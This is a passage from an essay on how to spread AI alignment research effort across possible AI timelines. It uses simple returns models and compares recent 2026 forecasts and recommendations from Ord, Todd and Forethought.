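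The main exception is a problem with several necessary parts. If each of k independent parts has a log-uniform prior with lower bound x, and all parts get equal effort, each extra researcher-year adds more to the chance of solving the whole problem than the last until each part has had x × e^(k−1). With the running example's lower bound, this point comes at about 7,400 researcher-years per part for three parts and 148,000 for six. Someone who thinks alignment needs six separate breakthroughs can therefore be very unsure how hard each one is and still have good reason to favour later deadlines.

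### When most of the probability is near

Recent forecasts have moved much of the probability into the next year or two. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

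Ord is less sure. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, before METR's estimate, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world, which he called the deadline for alignment, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters most of all. That is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates, but 18 months of forecasts are weak evidence about the 2030s.

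Under logarithmic returns, the choice between these forecasts matters less than it seems. Suppose the deadline is either one year away or in 2038, and total effort grows at 25% a year. The field will have done about 16 times as much work by the later date. If present work is equally relevant to both dates and attracts no further work, early work is better whenever the one-year deadline is more than about 6% likely. Under Lifland and colleagues' range, early work would be 8 to 29 times as valuable as late work.

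AI labour could shrink that advantage. If AI systems multiplied the field's total effort by ten during the coming year, human work would be a much smaller share of the total, and the break-even chance would rise from 6% to 33%. A larger increase of the same kind before 2038 would restore the advantage. The comparison depends on how much work each scenario will receive, which the date only roughly indicates.

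Neglect also matters little in a choice between close deadlines. The total will be 12,800 researcher-years one year from now and 16,500 two years from now, so an extra researcher-year is worth only 1.3 times as much for the nearer deadline. A planner should look mainly at how probable each deadline is and what people can finish in time.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that success may be worth more at some dates than at others. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. It warns that redoing the estimate on another day could easily change which date ranks highest. Even if the estimate is right, a 50% difference in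 value is small compared with the 16-fold difference in effort.

Forethought says that experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on shorter timelines, but that funders may have more influence if the deadline is nearer 2035. Money is harder to use quickly because new projects need time to hire and train people, and there may be few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars within a year. In the formula, money that nobody can turn into useful work before the deadline has a relevance of zero, however neglected the scenario is.

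In the interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that different people specialise in different dates. He agrees that work aimed at early dates is more neglected and more concrete, but objects to telling everyone to choose projects that will produce results within a year or two. A student who can't contribute to alignment by 2028 loses little by preparing for 2038, while an engineer already inside an AI company may be able to contribute most in the next twelve months.
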